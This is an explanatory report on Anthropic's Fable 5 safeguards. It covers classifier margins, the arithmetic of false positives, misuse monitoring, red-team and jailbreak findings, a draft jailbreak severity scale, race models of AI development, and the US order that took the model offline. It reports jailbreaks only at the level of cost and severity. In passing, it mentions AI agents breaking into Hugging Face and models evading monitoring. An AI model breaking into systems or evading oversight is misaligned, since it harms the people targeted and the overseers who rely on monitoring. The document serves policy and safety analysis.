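A wide margin makes harmful requests less likely to pass as innocent ones, and it makes many jailbreaks less serious. If a user gets only slightly past the boundary, the model does something that Anthropic was blocking as a precaution, such as routine defensive work. Anthropic calls this a minor jailbreak. A narrow harmful jailbreak, which produces a specific kind of dangerous output, is more serious, and a universal one is worse still. Knowing only that somebody has jailbroken Fable 5 is therefore not enough to judge the danger.

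The margin was even wider in biology, where the classifiers blocked almost every query at launch. Anthropic had tested whether its models could predict how genetic changes affect the assembly of the outer shell of a virus used in gene therapy. Its strongest models did better than specialised protein models, without being trained for the task. The company concluded that the model fell short of its threshold for helping to create novel biological or chemical weapons, but the system card calls this "a much less clear judgment" than for earlier models.

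In August, Anthropic retrained the biology classifier with more detailed rules about harmless uses, and biology-related fallbacks fell by about 85% in its tests. Questions about symptoms or lab results now usually reach Fable 5, while questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design still go to a fallback model, which by then was Opus 5. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) says that waiting for a more precise classifier would have delayed the whole model's release by weeks or months.

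Anthropic chose how wide to make the margin, partly so it could launch sooner. Dianne Penn told Fortune (2026) that Anthropic expected to block some benign requests at first but wanted to make the model generally available, safely, "as soon as we could". The company's stated reason was the benefit to users. It also had a commercial reason to hurry because it has strong rivals, and it isn't possible to tell from the launch alone which reason mattered more.

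### Why most blocked requests can be harmless

Even an accurate classifier can block more harmless requests than harmful ones, because harmful requests are rare. The following example uses invented numbers.

Suppose that 100 out of 100,000 sessions with a model involve a seriously harmful request. The developer can use a narrow setting, which catches 80% of harmful sessions and wrongly blocks 1% of harmless ones, or a wide setting, which catches 98% and wrongly blocks 4%.

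| Invented example | Narrow setting | Wide setting |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful sessions blocked | 80 | 98 |
| Harmful sessions missed | 20 | 2 |
| Harmless sessions blocked | 999 | 3,996 |
| Share of blocked sessions that are harmless | 92.6% | 97.6% |

The wide setting cuts the number of missed attacks from 20 to 2, which is a large gain if each could cause serious damage. It also adds about 3,000 mistaken blocks, or roughly 167 for each additional attack stopped. It blocks about 4.1% of all sessions, so nearly every block can be a mistake even when the total is below 5%, as it was in Anthropic's report.

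The share of blocks that are correct is *pc* / (*pc* + (1 − *p*)*f*), where *p* is the share of sessions that are harmful, *c* the share of those the classifier catches, and *f* the share of harmless sessions it wrongly blocks. When *p* is tiny, *f* matters far more than *c*. In the wide setting, catching every attack would raise the share of correct blocks only from 2.4% to 2.44%. Cutting the false-positive rate by 60%, from 4% to 1.6%, would raise it to 5.8%. For half the blocks to be correct, the false-positive rate would have to fall to about 0.1%.

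Harmful requests should be much rarer among vetted security professionals than among the public. If one session in 100,000 were harmful, the wide setting would block about 4,000 harmless sessions to stop at most one attack. That is a good argument for giving these users Mythos 5, provided the vetting works and nobody steals their accounts.

The value of *p* is hard to know because people try to hide harmful intent. Without knowing *p*, neither Anthropic nor its critics can say exactly how much the margin helps. Complaints from blocked users show that false positives happen, but whether the margin is too wide also depends on how bad a missed attack would be.

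### Data retention and monitoring

Some attacks are visible only across many requests. Each step in a campaign to spy on an organisation may look ordinary, and people searching for a jailbreak usually need many attempts. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* gives this as the reason for keeping everything users send to Mythos-class models, and the models' answers, for 30 days.

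Consumers saw no change, because Anthropic already kept their conversations. The rule affected businesses that had arranged for zero data retention, including those that bought access through Amazon, Google or Microsoft. These businesses had to give up some privacy to help guard against misuse by others. Anthropic promised not to train models on the data. By default its staff can't read the conversations. A small group of approved reviewers can open them only through a controlled process, for instance after an automated system flags something, and a log records every access. Anthropic deletes the data after 30 days unless a system has flagged it or the law requires the company to keep it.

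The 30-day data retention rule lasted less than three months in its original form. Businesses objected that it made the models hard to use with sensitive information (Willing, 2026, *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1*). In September, Anthropic announced a system in which customers keep the data on cloud storage they control and, by default, carry out any human review themselves. Until that system is ready, eligible customers can use Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 with no retention. Anthropic was evidently willing to forgo 30 days of records for some well-known companies, though in June it had required them from all customers.

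Since June, Anthropic has also had Claude assess its own conversations. After each answer, the system adds a short instruction for Claude to classify whether the request was potentially harmful, what kind of harm it involved and how urgently a person should review it. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) compared Fable 5's self-assessments with the labels of a stronger AI classifier. At a false-positive rate of 1%, the method flagged 78% of the conversations that the classifier labeled potentially harmful and 94% of those it labeled high priority. These figures measure agreement between two AI systems, so they don't count any harm that both missed.

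Self-assessment has uncovered large-scale misuse that Anthropic's other methods had not identified, so the guardrails in place at launch did not find everything. That misuse may not have involved hacking, because self-assessment covers all kinds of harm. Self-assessment also happens after the model answers, when the user may already have what they wanted, but it can help Anthropic find repeat offenders and improve its blocking classifiers.

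### What testers found

Before the launch, Anthropic had people try to defeat the guardrails, a practice called red-teaming. It ran a bug bounty, which offered to pay outside researchers for finding failures, and more than 1,000 hours of testing produced no universal jailbreak. One external partner sent the model single-message requests for help with cyberattacks, some using 30 publicly known jailbreak methods, and Fable 5 complied with none. In another evaluation, the classifiers prevented Fable 5 from making any progress on hacking tasks, but this only shows that the guardrails work when nobody tries to evade them.

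Anthropic reported at launch that the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, had made progress towards a universal jailbreak in a brief first round of testing. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), a proposal from the Washington think tank CNAS, summarises the system card as saying that the institute developed a jailbreak for single exchanges within hours and extended it to longer agent tasks within days. On 30 June, Anthropic wrote that nobody had yet discovered a universal jailbreak for Fable 5. These statements are compatible if the institute's method unlocked only some of the harmful uses. The institute's specialist team made more progress in days than the bounty's participants did in 1,000 hours, so the number of hours spent trying to break the guardrails is a poor measure of their strength.

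An attacker's likely costs are more informative. In July the research organisation FAR.AI tested four leading models under identical conditions. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports that it found no universal jailbreak for Fable 5 or OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol below an estimated $14,000, and that the cost of breaking the models varied more than a hundredfold. Anthropic had added another classifier since launching Fable 5 in June, so the version tested was not quite the original. The result supports Anthropic's claim to have unusually strong guardrails, but $14,000 is not much money for a state or a successful criminal group. Anthropic says it aims to make any remaining jailbreaks so slow and costly that it can detect them before anyone uses them at scale, so it is relying on monitoring as well as classifiers.

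### The Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale

In June, Apostol Vassilev, a scientist at the US standards agency NIST, published a mathematical proof that no finite set of guardrails can withstand every hostile prompt. The practical problem is then judging how serious a particular jailbreak is. Anthropic outlined a way to do this on 30 June and a few days later published a draft of the Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale, which it was working on with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners.

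The scale scores a jailbreak on four axes:

- Capability gain: how far the jailbreak takes attackers beyond the tools they already have.
- Breadth: how many different targets or kinds of attack it works for.
- Ease of weaponisation: how little effort and skill it takes to turn the jailbreak into a working attack.
- Discoverability: how easily an attacker could learn the technique.

Assessors add the scores to get a level from CJS-0 (informational) through low, medium and high to CJS-4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. Assessors can raise the calculated level if they think it understates the danger, for example because no quick fix exists, but they can't lower it.

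If a jailbreak adds no capability, scoring stops and it is rated CJS-0, no matter how broad, easy or well known it is. Anthropic's published examples include a simple database attack copied from common tutorials, which rates CJS-0, and a publicly shared prompt that disables a model's safety behaviour across many offensive tasks, which rates CJS-4 (Mitchell, 2026, *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks*).

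The zero rule makes sense, because an attacker gains nothing from tricking a model into doing what a free tool does anyway. But the result depends heavily on the baseline, the set of tools with which assessors compare the model. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used logging software that became public in December 2021. If somebody had jailbroken a model that month and used it to find the flaw, when no other tool could, the capability gain would have been substantial. The same model behaviour today would provide no capability gain, since every scanner detects Log4Shell, and the jailbreak would be rated CJS-0.

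The baseline can also change when a competitor releases a comparable model, because Anthropic counts other, weaker AI models among the existing tools. A jailbreak's severity can then fall. OpenAI's Astra is a difficult case because it will do more hacking for vetted users than for the public. If assessors include what vetted users can get from it, many jailbreaks of Fable 5 will look minor. Fewer will if they include only what is available to the public. Assessors also have to consider speed, since a jailbroken model might find the same flaws as a weaker one but in an hour instead of a month. The draft accounts for this by giving a high score to a jailbreak that greatly speeds up experts' work.

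Anthropic had an interest in how the scale was designed. It drafted the scale after the government restricted Fable 5 over a jailbreak that Amazon found, while arguing that weaker models could identify the same flaws. If an assessor fully accepted that argument, the capability gain would be zero and the jailbreak would be rated CJS-0. But CNAS had proposed its own scale on 26 June, four days before Anthropic's outline. That scale also treats access to already available capabilities as less severe, which suggests that comparing jailbreaks against those capabilities is reasonable despite Anthropic's interest.

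The proposals differ mainly in who would make the comparison. CNAS wants the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (the Commerce Department's AI testing body) and the National Security Agency to reproduce each reported jailbreak and try it on other developers' models, so the government's own tests would set the baseline. CNAS's axes are universality, depth, unlocks (how dangerous the resulting material is) and diffusion (how many people could obtain or reproduce the jailbreak). Depth, which has no direct counterpart in Anthropic's draft, measures whether a jailbreak works for one exchange, a whole conversation or a long task that the model carries out as an agent. This matters because a serious cyberattack usually takes many steps.

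*Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?*, an article in the security newsletter Resilient Cyber, calls Anthropic's four criteria a solid foundation but objects to leaving the scale with the companies whose models it grades. Its author would prefer a body such as OWASP, a nonprofit that maintains security standards and is developing a broader scoring system for AI flaws. The author is a founding member of that scoring project, as are representatives of Anthropic, and so also has a stake in the question.

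The article also argues that the scale leaves out how people are using the model. The same jailbreak is far more dangerous in a system that can change a company's live software than in a customer service chatbot. CVSS, the standard severity score for software flaws on which Anthropic modelled its scale, has a similar limitation. The US cybersecurity agency CISA has stopped basing its repair deadlines for federal agencies on CVSS because the score doesn't reflect whether anyone is exploiting a flaw or whether attackers can reach the affected system. The article's objection is strong if a company uses the scale to decide which of its own systems to protect first. It matters less to a government deciding whether a model should stay on sale, since an attacker with an account can choose how to use the model.

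Anthropic does not appear to have published a revised jailbreak severity scale by early December 2026. When it launched Fable 5.1 in September, it reported finding no evidence of a "critical-severity" jailbreak in Fable 5, Opus 5 or the new model. Critical is the highest level on its draft scale, so the statement does not rule out that testers found jailbreaks rated high.

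## How competition changes what a developer will accept

A developer with guardrails as strict as Fable 5's annoys some customers, and a rival with looser guardrails can try to win them over. This is the usual reason people expect competition to make AI companies less careful. Blocked requests lose sales, and safety work takes time and staff, so a company that skimps on it can get to market sooner. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) adds that a race to build superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, would probably divert resources from safety research and encourage secrecy. Huamani (2026), in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, reported that senior employees of several leading developers had signed a statement in July acknowledging "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" their work.

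Competition can also have the opposite effect. If a government can keep a developer out of a market, the developer risks losing customers to rivals each day it is excluded, so it may quickly accept a condition that a company without rivals would fight.

### Racing to the precipice

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) turns the usual argument into a mathematical model in which *n* teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum *µ*, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Its score is *c* − *s*, so precautions slow it down, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

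A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0, whoever causes it. If another team succeeds, it gets 1 − *e*, where *e* is the "enmity" between teams. At *e* = 0 a team doesn't mind who wins, while at *e* = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. The parameter *µ* sets how much ability matters compared with cutting corners. When it is large, differences in ability usually decide the race, and a team gains little by dropping its precautions.

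The paper looks for the Nash equilibrium, the set of choices from which no team would gain by departing alone. Suppose first that nobody knows how capable any team is, including their own. All the teams then choose the same *s*, and each wins with probability 1/*n*. If one team lowers its safety by a tiny amount *ε*, its chance of winning rises by *ε*/*µ*. Winning, instead of letting a rival win, is worth *se* to it, so the expected gain is *εse*/*µ*. But the team has also made its own AI more dangerous in the cases where it would have won anyway, at an expected cost of *ε*/*n*. Teams stop cutting precautions when the gain equals the cost:

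*s* = *µ*/(*en*)

This holds when *µ* is below *en*; above that, every team chooses complete safety. The risk of disaster is 1 − *s*. With *µ* = 1 and *e* = 1, two teams choose a safety level of one half and face a 50% risk, while five teams choose one fifth and face an 80% risk. Extra teams raise the risk because each team is less likely to win, and so has less to lose by making its own AI dangerous.

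If each team knows its own capability but not the others', the most capable team always wins, and less capable teams take more risks. Each team's safety level is *c*/(*en* − *e* + 1), up to a maximum of 1. If everyone knows everyone's capability, the most capable team still wins, but it chooses a safety level of *Δ*/*e*, again up to 1, where *Δ* is its lead over the runner-up. A leader with a rival close behind takes hardly any precautions, because if it took more, the rival could gain by cutting its own and overtaking.

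The table shows the risk of disaster that the paper's formulas give when *µ* = 1.

| What teams know | Two teams, *e* = 1 | Five teams, *e* = 1 | Two teams, *e* = 0.5 | Five teams, *e* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing about capability | 50% | 80% | 0% | 60% |
| Only their own capability | 67% | 83% | 56% | 72% |
| Everyone's capability | 67% | 83% | 42% | 67% |

Lower enmity reduces the risk in every row, and the risk is always lowest when teams don't know any team's capability, including their own. Extra teams increase the risk except at high values of *µ* when teams know only their own capability. In that case, only weak teams take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win when there are more teams.

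The race model fits staged releases only loosely. It has a single prize, while OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all sell AI models and keep overtaking one another. It also assumes that a disaster hurts every team as much as possible, so the teams have more reason to be careful than a company whose product would mainly harm strangers. It leaves out customers, courts and governments.

Later work relaxes some of these assumptions. In *To regulate or not* (2019), developers must complete a certain number of steps to reach the prize. Safe developers pay an extra cost and move more slowly, and the outcome depends partly on how near the prize is. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) put pairs of people in a similar position. They repeatedly chose between safe and unsafe development without knowing how long the race would last. Unsafe choices brought faster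 progress and higher immediate payoffs, but built up a private risk that could reach 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group.

The experiment suggests that unsafe choices depended on early habits, the opponent's behaviour and fear of falling behind, as well as people's attitudes to risk. Participants didn't have boards, safety teams or published policies, so the effect may not be the same size in companies. But the experiment gives some reason to expect that a developer will be most tempted to cut corners just after a rival has overtaken it.

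### How much is a delay worth?

A developer with a nearly finished model often has to decide whether to release it now or later. *Racing to Ruin* (2026), an economic model of a race, includes a formula for this decision. Suppose a released model earns an income of *π* a year until a disaster ends it, the yearly rate of such disasters is *λ*, and the developer discounts future income at a rate *r*. The release is then worth *π*/(*r* + *λ*). Waiting reduces *π* if rivals take customers in the meantime, but it can reduce *λ* if the developer uses the time to improve its guardrails. A short delay is worthwhile if the fall in *λ*, divided by *r* + *λ*, is greater than the proportional fall in income.

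In an invented example, *r* is 10%, *λ* is 5%, and waiting a month costs 1% of all future income. Waiting is worthwhile only if it cuts the yearly risk by more than 0.15 percentage points, from 5% to below 4.85%. If rivals waited too, the month might cost only 0.2% of future income, and a cut of more than 0.03 points would be enough.

A developer can therefore have good commercial reasons to delay a model even in a competitive market, as OpenAI did with Astra. But *λ* includes only disasters that end the developer's own income. If a model helps criminals rob strangers but its sales don't fall, the formula gives the developer no reason to wait.

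### When cooperation pays

In July 2026, after OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) described the developers' problem as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing, whatever the other does, although both would be better off if both slowed down.

*The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) identified five factors that make cooperation more likely. The table shows where each factor fits in a simple two-company game, in which cooperating means developing AI responsibly even if that is slower.

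| Factor | Meaning | In the game |
|---|---|---|
| High trust | The company expects its rival to cooperate | Probability *p* is high |
| Shared upside | Both do well if both cooperate | Payoff *A* is high |
| Low exposure | Cooperating alone does little damage | Payoff *B* is not too low |
| Low advantage | Exploiting a careful rival brings little gain | Payoff *C* is low |
| Shared downside | Both do badly if neither cooperates | Payoff *D* is low |

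A company does better by cooperating if *pA* + (1 − *p*)*B* is greater than *pC* + (1 − *p*)*D*. In a prisoner's dilemma, *C* is greater than *A* and *D* is greater than *B*, so even complete trust isn't enough unless the payoffs change first. Suppose instead that *A* is 10, *B* is 0, *C* is 8 and *D* is 4. Each company now prefers to cooperate if it is more than two-thirds sure that the other will, so whether they cooperate depends on trust.

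Researchers disagree about whether AI developers are really in a prisoner's dilemma. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, argue that the case for racing to artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people at most tasks) treats the situation as one but gets the payoffs wrong. In their view, racing increases several risks to the racer, its benefits may be smaller than its supporters think, and it makes opponents more likely to race too. If they are right, racing isn't in a developer's own interest. Askell and colleagues similarly attributed some of the problem to mistaken beliefs, such as an excessive focus on getting ahead of others instead of on absolute gains and losses, and recommended correcting them.

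This argument is more convincing for a catastrophe that would hit everyone than for ordinary releases. In an ordinary release, a company can lose a large customer because its classifier blocks too much, and it would be right to count that as a real loss.

### Why exclusion makes a developer give in

So far, developers have been choosing their own precautions. The calculation changes if an outside party can stop them from selling. A developer should then accept a condition if

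*C* < *L* × *T*

where *C* is now the cost of meeting the condition, *L* is the loss for each day out of the market, and *T* is the number of days it expects to hold out before it gets back in without the condition.

Here is an example in which all the numbers are invented. A government bans a developer's main model, which brings in $20 million a day, until the developer adds a new guardrail. The guardrail would cost $250 million in engineering, computing power and lost business. The developer expects that if it refuses, a court will lift the ban after 30 days.

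| Invented example | Without rivals | With strong rivals |
|---|---|---|
| What customers do | Most wait and buy later | Most switch, and some never return |
| Loss per day | $4 million | $30 million |
| Loss over 30 days | $120 million | $900 million |
| Cost of the condition | $250 million | $250 million |
| Best choice | Refuse | Accept |

When a developer has rivals, its daily loss is higher than its daily sales because the loss includes future purchases by customers who don't come back. The developer would then accept the condition if it expected to hold out for more than about eight days, compared with about 62 days without rivals. The loss is smaller if the ban covers only the newest model and customers can make do with an older one from the same company.

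The inequality assumes that holding out always works. If it works only with probability *q*, and the developer otherwise has to meet the condition, the developer should accept when *qC* is less than *LT*. With a 40% chance of success, even the company without rivals should give in, because 40% of $250 million is $100 million, less than the $120 million it would lose by waiting. But giving in can invite further demands, which a sensible developer would count as part of *C*.

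Delay hurts the government too. Its agencies may want the model, businesses that depend on it will complain, and a long ban on a domestic company helps foreign ones. As Huamani noted, the Trump administration has often said it wants American developers to stay ahead of Chinese ones, so a long ban would work against one of its aims. If the developer in the example thought the government would give up after a week, holding out would cost $210 million, and it should refuse. Both sides therefore have a reason to look more patient than they are.

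The cost of a condition also depends on whether it applies to competitors. Suppose $190 million of the $250 million comes from customers who leave for a rival without the guardrail. If every developer had to add it, those customers would have no better alternative, and the cost would fall to about $60 million. A company might therefore oppose a condition that applies only to it but support a law that imposes the same condition on everyone. The cost would fall less if customers could switch to foreign developers or to models with published weights.

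A developer may refuse some conditions even if refusing means a permanent ban from a market. Handing over a model's weights, for example, could destroy most of the company's value, and removing a guardrail that its founders and staff consider essential could defeat their purpose in working there. A ban can take away at most what the developer would have gained by staying in that market. If the developer would lose more than that by meeting the condition, no ban is long enough to make it agree. An outside party that has great leverage to get small changes may therefore have very little to get a fundamental one.

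### What company policies say about rivals

Several developers' safety frameworks address what competitors do. In April 2025 OpenAI added a clause saying it "may adjust" its requirements if another leading developer "releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards".

Under the clause's four conditions, OpenAI must first confirm that the risks have really changed, publicly acknowledge the adjustment, judge that the adjustment doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its own safeguards at a more protective level. Fortune (2025) reported that the clause drew criticism.

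There is a reasonable argument for the clause. If criminals can already get the same help from a rival's unguarded model, OpenAI's guardrails prevent less harm than before, while still blocking some legitimate users by mistake. But the clause lets the least careful developer lower the standard for the others, even if OpenAI's safeguards always stay slightly stronger than that developer's. OpenAI also decides for itself whether it has met the condition on overall risk. A second unguarded model can add to the danger, for instance if it is cheaper or better at a particular kind of attack.

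According to METR's review, Google DeepMind's framework says the company can treat its security for model weights as adequate if it matches or exceeds the security other developers use for models with similar capabilities or risks. This test is easier to meet when security is weak across the industry.

### Anthropic's change of February 2026

Anthropic went further than adding a clause and removed a commitment to pause from its framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, in version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that the original version, from September 2023, committed the company to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of danger. That commitment applied regardless of what other companies did.

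Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) now separates what the company plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The company's own plans still include firm promises, such as keeping protections against chemical and biological weapons at least as strong as they are now. Its recommendations for the industry are stricter, but Anthropic writes that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". It blames a collective action problem. If one careful company paused while others continued, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful company would lose its ability to do safety research on leading models.

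According to the policy, this situation "has not yet arisen". Anthropic was preparing for a future in which its promise might be too burdensome to keep, and had not been forced to break it. According to Semafor, an executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

In its announcement, Anthropic (2026) also gave reasons other than competition. Tests often couldn't show whether a model had crossed a threshold. In biology, its models passed most of the quick tests, so Anthropic could no longer make a strong case that the risk was low, but the tests weren't enough to show that it was high. The US government had also become less interested in regulation. And one company might be unable to build the strictest protections alone. In a report Anthropic cited, the research organisation RAND wrote that the security needed to stop the most capable state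 attackers was "currently not possible" and would probably require help from national security agencies.

These are good reasons to doubt that the old promise would have worked as intended, but weaker reasons to drop the duty to pause, because the promise was written for cases where a company can't build adequate protections. Fear of losing ground to rivals best explains why Anthropic relaxed the commitment instead of accepting a long pause.

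An appendix sets out what Anthropic will still do in relation to competitors. Anthropic's promises to delay apply only to "highly capable" models, roughly those that could double the pace of AI progress.

| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| It is clearly ahead, and no competitor will soon have such a model | Delay as needed until it can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
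| All competitors with such models have strong protections | Match or exceed them overall, and delay until it can |
| One competitor has a much better protection that Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay |

The table has no row for a close rival with weak protections. Anthropic has not promised to delay in that case, and it is also where Armstrong and colleagues' model predicts the least caution. The policy closely resembles the model, in which a leader's safety depends on the size of its lead, because Anthropic's duty to wait ends when it loses its lead.

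Anthropic can still pause development whenever it thinks that appropriate, and in April it added a sentence to the policy to make this clear (Anthropic, 2026, version history). It paused in November, when it postponed training its next model. But because Anthropic removed its commitment to pause, employees and outsiders can no longer point to a rule that requires Anthropic to do so.

Competition had also spread the original policy. Within a few months of its publication, OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks, which Anthropic counts among the policy's successes. But a developer gives up less by copying a framework than by halting a model that a rival is about to match.

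### Can rivals agree to slow down?

An agreement could let participating developers be cautious without losing customers to one another. Support for such an agreement grew during 2026. In early September, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that no developer had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep "scaling at maximum speed for much longer", as quoted in Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). On 12 September, Amodei published the essay that called for an industry-wide slowdown. Altman, Elon Musk of SpaceXAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said publicly the same day that they agreed.

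Six days later, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued the four companies in a federal court in California, seeking to represent subscribers across the country. According to Huamani, they argue that the companies illegally agreed to develop AI more slowly than competition would have required, and that this reduces the value of a subscription. They object to companies that "substitute collective restraint for individual accountability", but not to a company slowing down by itself.

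The plaintiffs have a point that a condition binding every developer shifts part of the burden to customers. Each developer loses fewer customers because they have no better alternative. Subscribers would also benefit if a slowdown prevented a disaster, but that benefit is harder to measure than a product delay.

Their evidence of an agreement looks weaker. It consists largely of public statements, including the July statement by employees, which asked for government support for a global effort to slow automated AI development. The companies' later behaviour doesn't look coordinated, since OpenAI was rolling out new models in November while Anthropic was holding back its own. Even with individual accountability, a developer that slows down alone may lose business to the others.

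Amodei had foreseen the legal difficulty in the September essay, where he asked the US government to mediate between developers, or at least to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Altman welcomed the idea of federal safety requirements but said OpenAI did not need to wait for an antitrust exemption or new legislation before starting. The two positions may be compatible, because developers can probably compare methods for testing a model with less legal risk than agreeing to limit how good their products become. The waiver Amodei described would cover conversations, so it might not protect such an agreement.

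Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican from Missouri, said at a Senate hearing that "there is no world" in which he would agree to an exemption. He argued that the most powerful companies in history could use it to collude and stifle competition. President Trump rejected the companies' calls for regulation. The plaintiffs object only to a private deal made without a law or an exemption, not to developers asking for either.

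### The proposal to limit perplexity

In November, OpenAI's Pachocki proposed common limits based partly on perplexity, which developers can measure and which scores how well a model predicts text. If a model typically gives the correct next word a probability of 10%, its perplexity is 10; at 20% it is 5, so lower is better. Researchers often use the logarithm of this number, called the pretraining loss. Developers would commit not to cross a limit until people's ability to understand and monitor AI had reached a particular milestone.

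Pachocki also published OpenAI's own figures. He acknowledged that they gave competitors "a clearer picture of where we stand" but thought that the need for shared safety measures outweighed this (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*). In Armstrong and colleagues' model, the risk is lowest when teams know nothing about one another's capability, which is a reason to worry about such openness. But Armstrong and colleagues also noted that secrecy can make it harder to build trust and reach agreements. Developers can also hardly keep to a common limit without measuring where they are.

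On 30 November Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, broadened the idea in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, which calls for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. The limits could loosen as safety methods improve and human abilities grow, but a developer would have to show that it had enough safeguards before passing each one. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, reports that OpenAI wants shared rules so that careful developers don't fall behind, and that it said its September pause came "at a real competitive cost".

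Altman and Brockman also wrote that they would "rather never build superintelligence" than build it in a way that surrendered humanity's control over its future. Taken literally, this means they would not give up human control for any reason. Nobody has yet tested whether OpenAI would hold to that if a rival were about to build superintelligence first. The proposal doesn't specify where the first limit should be, who would check compliance, or what would happen to a developer that broke the rules. Without those details, a company has little reason to trust that the others will stop when it does.

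Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He published Anthropic's loss figures in return and offered to work on shared measures, but argued that loss had three drawbacks as the basis for a limit.

The measure misses what a model learns in reinforcement learning, which comes after pretraining. *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese news report from 凤凰网, gives Kaplan's examples, all of them OpenAI models. GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same loss but scored 127 and 142.5 on a general capability index. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored 137 to o3's 149. A limit on loss would therefore have stopped GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3.

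Developers could also cheat, with almost no downside, by changing their training so that the loss looks worse while the model remains just as useful. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, point out that a developer could surely build an extremely capable model that never uses the letter "Z". Such a model would be bad at predicting ordinary text, so its perplexity would make it look weaker than it was. They still think a perplexity limit would be harder to game than a promise to write a convincing safety argument, and that it would do some good, though less than other ways of slowing down.

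Kaplan's remaining concern was that a limit on pretraining alone would push companies to do more reinforcement learning, which he considers more likely to produce models that don't behave as people intend. Anthropic has thousands of training environments for reinforcement learning, and it has evidence that faulty ones contributed to some recent incidents. Kaplan would also track a model's overall capability after training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research.

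Pachocki had already listed some of these weaknesses, including the failure to count progress outside pretraining, so the two companies disagree less than the exchange might suggest. Both want common limits, but neither has proposed a number. Kaplan says developers could adopt the idea individually. That may be easier to defend against an antitrust claim than a joint agreement, but each company could then drop its limit without the others' consent, as Anthropic did with its commitment to pause.

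## The US order that took Fable 5 offline

On Friday 12 June 2026, three days after Anthropic put Claude Fable 5 on sale, the US Commerce Department ordered the company to stop all foreign nationals from using Fable 5 or the less guarded Mythos 5. Anthropic could not reliably tell which of its users were foreign, so it switched both models off for everyone that night. The US government had never before explicitly limited the release of a leading AI model, as Herrera and Nolan reported in *The week that changed AI* (2026).

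The order followed a warning from Amazon that its researchers had jailbroken Fable 5. The administration and Anthropic agree that officials asked the company to withdraw the model and that it didn't. They disagree about how dangerous Amazon's finding was and how much officials told Anthropic before it had to decide.

### From the launch to the shutdown

Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* reports that, according to a source close to Anthropic, the company told officials several times that Fable 5 would launch on Tuesday 9 June, and they did not object. A person close to the company told Reuters that the government had helped test the model and approved its release, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). No law required Anthropic to get approval.

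Amazon's researchers tested Fable 5 that week and documented a jailbreak that, by their account, gave access to information useful in a cyberattack. Amazon promptly told Anthropic. On Thursday 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the jailbreak to White House officials during a call already scheduled on another subject. They encouraged him to raise it with Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who was leading the administration's response to Mythos because of the danger to the financial system. Jassy spoke to Bessent the same day. According to Herrera and Nolan, Jassy also said he was worried about the hacking abilities of all the leading models, including those of other developers.

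Amazon gave officials its report that night. Axios reported that at least five other companies called senior officials between Thursday evening and Friday morning, though GeekWire counts Amazon as one of the five. CNAS wrote that researchers at several other companies had also jailbroken the model, while Axios mentions only calls. The other companies' names are not public, so it is hard to know whether the government had several independent findings or heard from several companies worried about the same one.

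National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross responded by calling a meeting of top White House officials, according to The Decoder's *Amazon and five other companies reportedly triggered the government crackdown*. The table lists the next day's main events in Eastern Time.

| 12 June | Event | Whose account |
|---|---|---|
| Early in the day | Officials start trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model | An administration official |
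| 1 pm | The government phones Anthropic and gives it 90 minutes to take both models down | An Anthropic source |
| Afternoon | Amodei argues with senior officials and does not agree to withdraw the model | Both sides |
| 5:21 pm | The Commerce Department's letter arrives | Anthropic |
| About 10 pm | Users lose access | Press reports |

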